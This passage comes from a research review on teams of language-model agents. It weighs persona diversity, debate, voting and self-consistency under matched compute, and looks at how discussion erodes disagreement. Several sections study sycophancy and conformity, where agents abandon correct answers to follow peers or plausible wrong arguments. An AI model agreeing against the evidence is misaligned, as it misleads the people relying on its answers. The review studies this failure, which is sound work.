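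Prompts can also push a model toward one answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a person or an AI had written German texts, and told them how common AI texts were. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, adjusted their odds by less than the stated frequency warranted, while most models trained as assistants adjusted theirs by more than it warranted. A stated frequency works much like the starting belief in a persona prompt.

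Ji concludes that the panel mostly shifted thresholds, and the RAGTruth results fit this well. The panel accepted fewer unsupported claims than the single agent (45% compared with 56%), but also fewer supported ones (77% compared with 84%). With abstentions counted as errors, as Ji does, sensitivity, or the ability to tell supported claims from unsupported ones, barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.85. The VitaminC results fit less well, because the panel accepted many more supported claims (76% compared with 58%) and hardly any more unsupported ones. Sensitivity rose from about 1.9 to 2.3, but the panel's agents also ran on a different model from the single agent, which may explain the improvement.

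### Different models

Using different models makes more difference than personas did in the study by Coburn and colleagues, at least when the models are small. In the study by Fortuna and Bertalanič, copies of one model had correlations of 0.64 to 0.93 on questions with a right answer, while five small models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.54. When those five models estimated quantities, averaging their answers gave an error 26% lower than the typical model's, compared with a reduction of about 6% from averaging five answers from a single model.

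But different models still share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%.

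In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Rewording the prompt barely changed the equivalent number of judges, to 2.17, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Kohli didn't test personas, which change a prompt more than rewording does.

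People seem to make more varied mistakes than AI models do. Kohli estimates that panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, although the comparison favors people because the majority human answer counted as correct. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, three forecasters are worth 1.2 independent ones, compared with 2.1 at a correlation of 0.2.

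Mixing strong and weak models lowers the correlation between their errors, but the weak ones also make more mistakes. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, pairs of leading models had an average correlation of 0.44 on one dataset, while pairs of a leading and a small model had a correlation of only 0.07. The mixed panel still voted less accurately than the three leading models from different companies.

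Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Models Work Well Together?*, test each model on practice questions, then choose a team of three using a score that rewards individual accuracy, errors on different questions, and different distributions of confidence over the possible answers. Accuracy has by far the largest weight. From a pool of 11 small models, the method chose teams that averaged 75.5% on seven benchmarks, compared with 74.7% for teams chosen by accuracy alone. Both methods chose the same team on four of the benchmarks, so the gain came from the other three, where the new method replaced a strong but redundant model with a more complementary one.

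A designer could choose personas in the same way. They would need to run each persona several times on questions with known answers and check whether a skeptic and an enthusiast get the same questions wrong less often than two skeptics do. They could also measure each persona's sensitivity to see whether the persona changed more than the agent's threshold for accepting a claim.

### Different evidence and tools

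Two agents with the same outdated information can make the same mistake even if they run on different models. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, using agents that proposed changes to computer systems, such as restarting a job or altering a database. Two checks had to approve each change. The second check used either the same model as the first or a different one, and read either the same data source or an independent one.

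When two different models relied on the same source, which was often out of date, they approved 62.9% of the unsafe changes. When the second check used an independent source, the figure fell to 22.9%. Across the experiment, changing the source reduced wrong approvals by 40.9 percentage points, and changing the model reduced them by 11.3. Zheng and colleagues had built the benchmark around faulty data, which gives a second source an obvious advantage. A second source did not help when they tested the same small models on financial questions.

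Tools can provide new evidence even when every agent runs on the same model. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes how a checker can look up a source or recompute a value that the original agent never examined. Both agents have the same tools, but the checker uses them on a specific claim that is in doubt. Errors can still survive if no agent checks the claim or if the available evidence can't settle it.

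The persona studies by Ji and by Coburn and colleagues gave every agent the same text and no way to investigate further. Agents that do research can gather their own evidence, so their temperaments have more chances to produce different errors. But different analyses don't always bring better information, as Miao and colleagues' opposed agents showed on the shuffled data. If a skeptic only demands stronger evidence from results the team already has, a designer could get the same effect by raising a single agent's evidence threshold.

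## Mixed teams against repeated samples of one agent

The last premise in the case for a mixed team is that it gains more than a uniform team would from the same amount of computation. This is easiest to test on questions with known answers, because a program can score every response. The mixed team is usually compared with self-consistency, which takes a vote among repeated answers from one agent.

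### What a debate costs

Three agents that debate for three rounds produce nine answers. If they do better than an agent that answered once, either the discussion or the eight extra answers may have helped. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, separates the two effects in experiments that Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Yixuan Li published in 2025. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a majority vote among the five debaters' initial answers, given before they read one another's work, was right 74.7% of the time, so the discussion used extra computation and lowered accuracy.

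Counting answers understates the cost of a debate, because the agents also have to read. Let *K* be the number of agents, *T* the number of rounds and *r* the fraction of a sample's tokens that belong to the answer rather than the prompt. If each agent reads only its colleagues' latest answers, a debate uses as many tokens as this number of separate samples:

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

With three agents, three rounds and *r* = 0.5, the debate costs as much as 15 samples.

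Computation budgets seldom match exactly, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule for unequal ones. A team has shown a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much computation. If it fails to beat a baseline that used no more computation than the team, the experiment rules out a gain. An audit of nine studies found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared or reversed when the system was compared with repeated samples instead.

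*Think More or Read More?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. Under a fixed token budget, an agent that reads its colleagues' answers has fewer tokens left for its own reasoning. In the paper's model, debate therefore can't beat self-consistency unless reading those answers raises the maximum accuracy the agent can reach. A skeptical colleague might raise it by pointing out an error the agent would never have found by thinking for longer.

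### Early persona debates

Two well-known systems from 2023 gave their agents contrasting roles. In ChatEval, by Chan and colleagues, evaluators with different roles discuss the quality of a text. Liang and colleagues had an "angel" argue for an answer and a "devil" argue against it before a judge, because they had found that models otherwise settle on one solution too quickly. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) points out that neither paper compared its system with one using equal computation. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025) cites other early work reporting that teams mixing "stubborn" and "suggestible" agents beat uniform ones.

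Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, retested both systems and three other debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, allowing each debate method about six model calls per question. One baseline was a single agent that reasoned step by step and answered once. Across the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, ChatEval did significantly better than this agent in four and significantly worse in ten. The angel and devil system never did better and did worse in 28.

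The choice of baseline explains much of the earlier optimism. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% when it answered directly and 79.1% with ChatEval. A single agent told to think step by step scored 80.7%, and a vote among several such answers scored 82.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how many wrong answers each method corrected and how many right answers it overturned. The three systems with diverse roles did both often, and the other two did both less. One would expect this from agents instructed to disagree, but the systems differ in other ways too, so the roles may not be the cause.

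Zhang and colleagues tried four debate methods with each agent drawing at random on either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. Every method scored higher this way than the average of its scores with the two models separately. The best of these mixed debates averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 77.0% for GPT-4o-mini reasoning alone and 72.5% for the average of the two models reasoning alone. A designer could therefore have done as well by picking the better model.

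### Fifty personas and 23 models

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested mixed personas on a much larger scale, using 23 open-weight models with between 0.6 billion and 109 billion parameters. In the main comparison, three agents debated for three rounds and then voted. The control was a vote among nine separate answers from the same model.

The persona teams came from a list of 50 deliberately strange characters, including a pirate captain, a Zen master who speaks in riddles, a forensic pathologist who works backward from the failure, and a skeptic who always argues against the majority. For each model, Ferreira and colleagues chose the three personas whose representations in that model differed most.

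To do this, Ferreira and colleagues used a language model to turn each persona's description into a vector, a list of numbers that gives a direction in space. Two personas have a similarity of 1 if their vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They arranged the similarities in a grid and calculated its determinant. For two personas with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*². This is 0.19 for a similar pair (*s* = 0.9) and 0.96 for a dissimilar one (*s* = 0.2). For three personas, the determinant measures how much space their vectors span together.

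The table shows average accuracy across the 23 models, with 100 questions per task.

| Task | One answer | Plain debate | Vote of nine | Persona debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 90.0% |
| Grade-school math problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 73.9% |
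| Mean | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% | 81.9% |

On average, plain debate beat a single answer by 4.0 points, and voting beat it by 4.4. The persona teams generated just as many answers but gained only 1.5 points. The difference between plain debate and voting was statistically reliable only on the common-sense questions, where voting won. But the debates used 3.4 times as many total tokens as voting, because the agents kept rereading a growing transcript, so debate was less efficient even where the two were similarly accurate.

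On the fifth task, writing biographies of computer scientists, 51.8% of the persona teams' checkable claims were correct, compared with 55.6% for plain debate and 64.6% for the nine separate biographies. These figures are less reliable because only one of the three AI judges found a significant penalty for personas, and the scorers pooled the claims from all nine biographies, which accounts for part of their lead.

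Two technical faults could have changed the conclusions. Some debates grew too long for the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so agents returned empty answers that counted as wrong. This made plain debate look 1.8 points worse than voting, and fixing it almost eliminated the gap. On a set of very hard science questions, debate first appeared to lead by about three points because a setting had cut short the reasoning of eight models, which hurt separate answers more than debates. With the full reasoning allowance, voting scored 54.9% and debate 54.3%.

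All the persona teams debated rather than simply voting on separate answers, so the experiment can't show whether the personas worsened the first answers or the discussion.

### Is it the difference or the costume?

Agents as different as a pirate and a Zen master might fail to understand each other. If so, teams with more similar personas should do better. If personas themselves hurt performance, teams with similar ones should do just as badly.

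For each model, Ferreira and colleagues used the determinant to rank all 19,600 possible persona trios from most similar to most different, then tested 11 steps along that range. Accuracy fell most when agents went from having no persona to having three nearly identical ones. Compared with plain debate, it dropped by 4.3 points on the grade-school problems, 4.2 on the academic questions and 7.3 on the common-sense questions. As the personas became more different, accuracy stayed level or rose slightly, with a gain of 2.9 points on the academic questions.

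Ferreira and colleagues call this a "persona tax" and suggest that playing any persona uses capacity a small model needs to answer the question. They think different personas do slightly better than similar ones because similar personas push every agent toward the same errors, which a vote can't remove. The content of the persona mattered much more than its length. The harm varied by 21 points across personas, and description length explained less than 9% of the variation.

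The ladder shows that differences between personas did not cause the damage, but it is a weak test of whether those differences can help, because moving up the ladder made the descriptions more different without making the agents' first answers disagree more often. The second premise requires agents that make different mistakes, and this evidence suggests that a designer can't get them just by choosing personas with very different descriptions.

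Persona teams' disadvantage against matched voting was smaller for more capable models (a rank correlation of 0.46). With Llama 4 Scout, the largest model in the study, the persona team beat matched voting by 87% to 83% on the academic questions and 91% to 89% on the common-sense ones, where each percentage point is one question. It did worse on the grade-school problems and the biographies. Persona teams running on the much smaller Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.5-35B also beat matched voting on the academic and common-sense questions, by one to three questions, which weakens the idea that size made the difference.

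Personas could greatly change an individual model's accuracy. On arithmetic, Ministral 3 8B fell from 96% in plain debate to 54% with personas, while Phi-4 rose from 66% to 93%. A designer would have to test personas on the model the team will use.

### Different models, same budget

Mixing models avoids the performance loss from assigned personas, since every agent answers in its normal way. Ferreira and colleagues built 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote among nine separate answers, three from each member. Zhang and colleagues lacked this control when they mixed two models. The votes averaged 89.4% and the debates 88.4%. The gap was small but statistically reliable, and almost the same on a second set of questions.

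Mixing helped some of the weaker teams a great deal. On the knowledge questions, a debating team beat its own best member by at least ten points in 19 cases. But in those cases the vote gained 16.4 points over the best member and the debate gained 13.5, so the benefit came from having several models and didn't depend on discussion.

There were two small exceptions. Teams of only strong models scored 0.4 points higher when they debated. On the academic questions, teams of five agents running on four models, with the weakest model used twice, gained 2.8 points from debate. The study made many comparisons, so a few results like these could arise by chance.

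Other matched tests don't all favor the single agent. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites a workshop study in which debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 points with equal running time, a difference within the study's margin of error. It also cites an experiment on questions that require combining several facts. With equal reasoning tokens, one uninterrupted line of reasoning matched or beat five multi-agent designs, except when the experimenters had badly corrupted the source text.

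### Conservative and aggressive reviewers

Pirates and Zen masters are a long way from the temperaments a research team would use. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MARS*, tried something closer to an enthusiast and a skeptic. Their system imitates peer review:

1. An author agent answers the question and shows its reasoning.
2. Reviewers judge the answer separately, each giving a verdict, a confidence score and reasons.
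3. A meta-reviewer combines the reviews and accepts or rejects the answer.
4. If it rejects the answer, the author revises it using the meta-reviewer's advice.

In one version, the reviewers received contrasting personas, such as conservative and aggressive. Wang and colleagues compared this with ordinary reviewers on five models, using 100 questions per test and running each test three times. All five models did worse with the personas on graduate-level science questions, by an average of 2.5 points, and on grade-school math, by an average of 1.7 points. On MMLU, three models did better, one did the same and one did worse, for an average gain of one point.

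After reading the reviews, Wang and colleagues proposed two explanations. The first was that random sampling already made the reviewers differ, so the personas added little variety. The second was that aggressive reviewers often found fault with correct answers, which confused the meta-reviewer and led the author to change an answer that was right.

The second explanation is plausible when the author is usually right. Suppose the author answers 85 of 100 questions correctly and an aggressive reviewer's complaints spoil 5% of those answers, or about four. To break even, the reviewer must get more than a quarter of the 15 wrong answers fixed. Needless criticism should do less damage on hard tests, where there are fewer right answers to spoil, but the average loss was larger on the science questions, most of which a single agent got wrong. Perhaps the reviewers couldn't tell good answers from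 bad ones on those questions, so extra aggression only produced more bad advice.

The review system without personas often beat self-consistency, but with GPT-4o-mini on the science questions it used 7,903 tokens per question, compared with 2,910 for self-consistency. Under the rule for unequal budgets, that win doesn't show that reviewing beats sampling.

Pavlíček and colleagues compared opposed roles with a single judge in a fact-checking experiment that matched computation more closely. An advocate and a challenger each proposed quotations from the same file of evidence, and an auditor judged what each quotation established without knowing who had proposed it. A fixed program then reached a verdict or abstained. Out of 300 claims, a single judge using a nine-billion-parameter model was right about 186, and a vote among five readings by the same judge was right about 196. The system with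 opposed roles was right about only 153 to 164, depending on which models filled the roles, and abstained on almost half of the claims.

The roles were more useful as a check on the single judge. When the program kept the judge's verdict unless the hearing had reached one of its own, 195 verdicts were right, at about the same cost as the five votes. This roughly tied with asking one agent five times, but it also left a record of the quotations behind each verdict.

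### Several voices in one model

A single agent may compete well with a mixed team partly because it already challenges its own reasoning. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, often write phrases like "wait" or "that can't be right". Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that such a model simulates a conversation among people with different personalities and expertise.

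The study covered written reasoning on 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from ordinary models that included close relatives of both. Gemini 2.5 Pro read each text and estimated how many perspectives it contained. For each perspective, it filled in a short personality questionnaire, described the perspective's expertise and marked which words belonged to it. The reasoning models' perspectives varied more in agreeableness, openness, extraversion and emotional stability than those of their ordinary relatives, but less in conscientiousness. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included a disagreeable verifier that rechecked assumptions and a more open-minded voice that brought up similar reactions, much like a skeptic and an enthusiast.

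To check this method, Kim and colleagues gave Gemini transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers, and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check doesn't show whether Gemini finds several voices in the writing of one person who keeps changing their mind.

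The experiments used small models. In one, Kim and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity linked to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and amplified it while a model with eight billion parameters played a number game. The goal of the game is to combine given numbers to reach a target. For instance, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing the pattern lowered it to 23.8%. Amplifying the pattern also produced more self-posed questions, shifts of perspective and checks of results in the model's output.

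They also trained a model with three billion parameters on the same game. Although they rewarded only correct answers in the required format, the model developed more conversational habits. It learned faster when it had first studied solutions written as dialogues than when it had studied the same solutions written as monologues, reaching 38% accuracy after 40 training steps instead of 28%. The model that had studied neither eventually caught up with the one that had studied dialogues.

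These experiments support the idea that a conversational style of reasoning helps. They provide less evidence about temperament, because none of them varied how different the voices were while holding the rest of the conversation constant. Amplifying surprise may have worked mainly by making the model check its arithmetic.

If the proposal is right, adding a skeptic to a reasoning model partly duplicates what the model already does. This would fit Ji's experiment, in which the panel's large lead on one dataset disappeared when the single agent was a reasoning model. But a separate skeptic, unlike an inner voice, can start without having seen the first agent's reasoning and can gather evidence that the first agent lacks.

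### Stronger models and longer work

Current leading models are far more capable than those in the persona experiments, and the persona tax seems to shrink as models improve. The leading models also get nearly every question right on many short tests, so a team can add little. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models partly for that reason.

The closest tests on larger models address somewhat different questions. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) told agents running on four large models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, to be unkind, distrustful and uncooperative. In most experiments, every team member received the same personality. The agents argued much more, but on coding tasks three of the four models completed about as many milestones as before. In open-ended research discussions, three models completed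 30% to 66% fewer milestones, while Claude Sonnet 4 was unaffected. Part of the harm came from the hostile wording of the prompts. A good skeptic is hard to convince but need not be unkind, so these results are more useful as a warning about prompt wording than as a test of skepticism.

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had agents running on GPT-5.6 and two open-weight models discuss opinion questions, and told them to be friendly, neutral or hostile in each reply. Agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet in more than 90% of comparisons, their final choice was the same as their first. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment can't measure accuracy, but it shows that a prompt can make agents express much more disagreement without changing many of their choices.

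Tests on practical work have also found little benefit. In qualitative coding (sorting passages by theme), *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* found that personas affected how agents reached consensus but barely improved accuracy. *Agents with Feelings?* (2026) gave personalities and emotions to teams of software agents. Fearful and highly conscientious agents revised more and used more tokens, without consistently improving the results.

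Almost all the matched comparisons use questions that an agent can answer in one sitting, from information that every agent has. This may be the least favorable setting for a mixed team. Miao and colleagues' opposed agents, for instance, diverged only over repeated rounds of analysis. To test the fifth premise on work with repeated rounds, an experimenter could plant an effect of known size in a dataset and give it to two teams, one of five skeptics and five enthusiasts and the other of ten neutral agents. Both teams would run the same number of analyses and combine them by the same rule.

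## How discussion erodes disagreement

Agents that read one another's answers usually stop disagreeing. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), 94% to 99% of the groups that began divided were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate. When the agents reconsidered without seeing anyone else's answer, only about 36% of such groups ended up agreeing. Consensus collapse is the loss of disagreement during discussion, whether or not the shared answer is right. A team wants its agents to agree on the right answer, so a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself refute the third premise. It matters why the agents changed their answers and in which direction.

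### Why agents change their answers

An agent may switch to a colleague's answer because the colleague gave a better argument, because most of the team disagrees with it, whatever their reasons, or because its training made it agreeable. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so models pick up a habit of agreeing that researchers call sycophancy. All three causes can produce the same transcript, in which an agent gives one answer and then another.

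Following a majority can be sensible. Suppose a question has two possible answers and three agents are each right 70% of the time, independently. An agent that disagrees with both colleagues has only a 30% chance of being right, so it should switch. But if the two colleagues always make the same mistakes, the second adds no evidence, and the chance is 50%. Copies of one model share many errors, so a majority of copies is weaker evidence than a majority of independent agents.

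Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated some of these causes in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions, always starting from its first answer. It saw nothing from the other copies, only their answers, or their answers and reasoning. A copy that kept its answer in the first condition but adopted another copy's answer in the second had conformed, since it had read no arguments. One that switched only after reading the reasoning may have been persuaded.

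| What preceded the change | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request to reconsider, with no colleagues | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Colleagues' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Colleagues' reasoning as well | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

In 37% of the 5,200 cases, the agent changed its answer merely because the program asked again. This was the largest group of changes, so counting every change as social influence would greatly overstate that influence. Of the agents that kept their answer when asked again, 29% then conformed to their colleagues. Another 487 changed their answers after reading their colleagues' reasoning, slightly more of them from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Those agents had already resisted twice and may not be typical, but reading arguments didn't reliably lead them to the right answer.

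A bad argument can still persuade. Hao and colleagues picked 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, assigned it the right answer and showed it a wrong answer from one peer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when the peer only stated it, 78% when the peer added generic text that did nothing to solve the problem, and 87% when the peer gave a plausible but mistaken argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was misled less often, at 20%, 12% and 37%. The generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely, so susceptibility to such text varies between models.

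In another experiment, Hao et al. gave an agent four colleagues and controlled how many of them were right. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% with no correct colleague, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A lone skeptic who is right may therefore persuade very few colleagues when the majority is wrong.

None of this shows how much conformity comes from training. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) plausibly attributes conformity to training on human ratings. But the study tested only fully trained models, so it can't distinguish learned agreeableness from a reasonable guess that the majority is right.

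### Why talk can leave the average unchanged

Suppose each of several agents has a belief between 0 and 1 that a claim is true. In every round, each agent picks a colleague at random and moves a fixed share *s* of the way toward that colleague's belief. If agent *i* believes *xᵢ* and picks agent *j*, its new belief is

(1 − *s*)*xᵢ* + *s* *xⱼ*

On average, agent *i* moves by *s* times the difference between its colleagues' average belief and its own, so agents tend to move toward the team average. These expected moves sum to zero across the team because each agent is as likely to pull others toward its belief as to be pulled toward theirs. The team's expected average belief therefore stays the same while individual beliefs converge. If the claim is true, the agents agree more after discussion, but the team is no closer to the truth.

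In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove a similar result for agents that give discrete answers. They model each agent as an urn of colored balls, with one color for each possible answer. The agent's chance of giving an answer is the share of balls in its urn that have that answer's color. After each round, the agent adds one ball of the matching color for every answer the team gave, including its own.

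Suppose five identical agents each have an urn of ten balls, six of them for the right answer. On average, three of the five agents answer correctly, so each urn grows to nine right balls out of fifteen, which is still 60%. If four agents answer correctly, the share rises to 67%, and if only two do, it falls to 53%. Mathematicians call a quantity like this, whose expected next value always equals its present value, a martingale.

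Discussion can make a team less accurate even when its members stay equally accurate on average. Suppose five agents are each right 60% of the time, independently, on a question with two possible answers. A majority vote among them is right 68% of the time. If they instead keep copying randomly chosen colleagues until everyone agrees, the shared answer is right only 60% of the time, because the copying favors neither answer. Voting improves accuracy when errors are independent, and discussion can remove that independence before anyone votes.

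Real agents lean toward the majority more than random copying would predict. If agents copied each other at random, a group that split two to one would end with the majority's answer two times in three. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, the initial majority won 73% to 83% of the time when such a group became unanimous. Debate therefore gives a result closer to that of an immediate vote than random copying would, but it takes several more rounds of computation than the vote.

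The proof by Choi and colleagues assumes that agents count answers and ignore the quality of arguments, so it describes the effect of conformity and can't rule out useful persuasion. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate converges on the truth if it starts from a correct answer. Which proof applies depends on whether something in the discussion favors correct answers. Choi and colleagues showed how much this could help by using the answer key to lock each agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, average accuracy on seven tests was 83%, compared with 71% for ordinary debate.

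Agents' beliefs can also drift during discussion for reasons unrelated to the truth. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes populations of easily swayed agents whose average belief started at 0.50. The average settled at 0.50 with GPT-5.4, as the simple model predicts, but at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. Those last two models consistently misread other agents' positions in one direction, and the errors accumulated over the rounds.

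### One agent that never moves

When agents move toward each other's estimates, the moves cancel on average only if every agent updates by the same share. Suppose a skeptic gives a claim a probability of 0.3 and two colleagues each give it 0.7. If all three move the same share of the way toward a randomly chosen colleague, the team's average stays at about 0.57 in expectation. If the skeptic refuses to move while the others go halfway toward a randomly chosen colleague in every round, the average drifts toward 0.3.

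Half the time, each of the other two agents picks the skeptic and moves halfway to the skeptic's belief. Otherwise it picks the agent that shares its view and, on average, stays where it is. The expected gap therefore shrinks by a quarter each round. The two colleagues' expected belief falls from 0.70 to 0.60, 0.53 and 0.47 over the first three rounds, and to 0.32 after ten. Everyone ends up close to 0.3, even though the skeptic was outnumbered and offered no new evidence.

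A stubborn skeptic who wins over two colleagues saves the team from a mistake if the claim is false, but talks them out of a correct belief if it is true. Since the team ends up with the skeptic's opinion, the skeptic helps only if that opinion is right more often than the verdict its colleagues would have reached without it. The same is true of a stubborn enthusiast.

This result changes if the others are even slightly stubborn too. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) sets out a standard model in which each agent keeps giving some weight to its starting opinion. If that weight is a tenth in every update, the two colleagues in the example settle at about 0.42.

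Stubborn agents sway actual language models even less. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making a tenth of the agents stubborn moved the population's final average by at most 0.15. But the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 91% to 17% with a three-billion-parameter model, and from 100% to zero with a Llama model. Stubborn agents have had more influence in naming games, which have no right answer and only require agents to agree on a name for something. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a minority of scripted agents, which never changed what they said, overturned an established convention. On a research question, by contrast, a stubborn skeptic may be more likely to keep the team divided than to convert it.

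### Errors repaired and errors introduced

In experiments on questions with known answers, discussion made some groups more accurate and others less. Wynn and colleagues formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Some groups used a single model and others mixed them. They compared a vote on each group's first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate, using 100 questions per test and five repetitions. On common-sense questions, all ten groups did worse after debating, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. On MMLU, seven did worse and three did better. On grade-school math, four did worse and six did better.

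Debate raised the score of the group with one agent of each model by 5.6 points on MMLU and 3.4 on math, so mixed teams can correct errors. But the group's MMLU score after debate was 63.4%, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%. Discussion recovered only part of what the group lost by giving the weaker models two of the three votes. Nor did debate help reliably, since a group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Mistrals lost 7.0 points on MMLU.

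Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this with a prompt that promised a payoff for each correct answer and told the agent to maximize its total. The prompt didn't reduce harmful switches, and in many cases they increased.

Bertalanič and Fortuna used larger teams, each made up of ten copies of a small model. The copies answered, then revised twice, each time after seeing either the other nine copies' answers or only their own previous answer. A vote decided the result in both cases. The tasks were math problems with unusually large numbers and academic questions on subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

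| Model | Test | One answer | Revision alone | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Math | 25.6% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| Ministral 3 8B | Math | 24.7% | 48.3% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Math | 19.7% | 41.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Academic | 57.3% | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | Academic | 53.7% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Academic | 46.0% | 47.7% | 45.0% |

Debate never beat revision alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The gaps for Llama were too small to be statistically reliable. In another control, the agents read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen scored 63.2% on math this way, significantly better than when it read reasoning about the problem it was solving.

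Individual agents still corrected errors. On math, Qwen agents corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers after reading their colleagues' responses and abandoned only 6.9% of their right ones. Ministral agents abandoned 70% of their right answers on the same problems. Limiting how many colleagues each agent read made little difference on math. Qwen agents adopted the most common answer 69% of the time when they read two colleagues and 73% when they read nine.

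The most favorable evidence for discussion comes from Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*. Three copies of a model answered an MMLU-Pro question and then discussed it for three rounds. Over 6,925 debates, the team lost a correct majority 253 times. For 6,525 of these debates, Li and colleagues calculated that keeping the team's first verdict would have avoided 251 losses but missed 804 repairs, lowering accuracy by 8.5 points. Keeping the first verdict would be worthwhile only if losing a correct answer were at least 3.2 times as bad as missing a repair.

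Part of this gain may come from ties. When three agents gave three different answers, Li and colleagues used the alphabetically first answer as the team's verdict, a rule that discussion can easily improve on. In a follow-up, they left ties undecided and compared debate with private revision. Private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate when ties counted as wrong. When ties received the average credit for a random pick, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favor of debate to 0.4 points against it. Much of debate's advantage therefore came from resolving ties.

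How often agents revise their answers is a poor guide to how often discussion overturns a correct majority. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised answers at nearly the same rate, but Llama teams lost 8.5% of their correct majorities and Sonnet teams lost 2.2%. Reasoning models also lost some correct majorities and repaired some wrong ones. With gpt-oss-20b set to low reasoning effort, 43 correct majorities were lost and 78 wrong ones repaired, while a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output lost 87 and repaired 42.

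### Peacemakers and troublemakers

If agents concede too easily, a designer might tell some of them not to. Yao, Shang and colleagues (*Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, 2025) wrote eight prompts for different degrees of agreeableness. At level 1, the "troublemaker" is told to reason independently and be willing to disagree. At level 8, the "peacemaker" is told to put harmony first, even ahead of accuracy. This is one of the closest tests of mixed temperaments because the prompts vary readiness to revise while leaving other parts of a temperament mostly unchanged.

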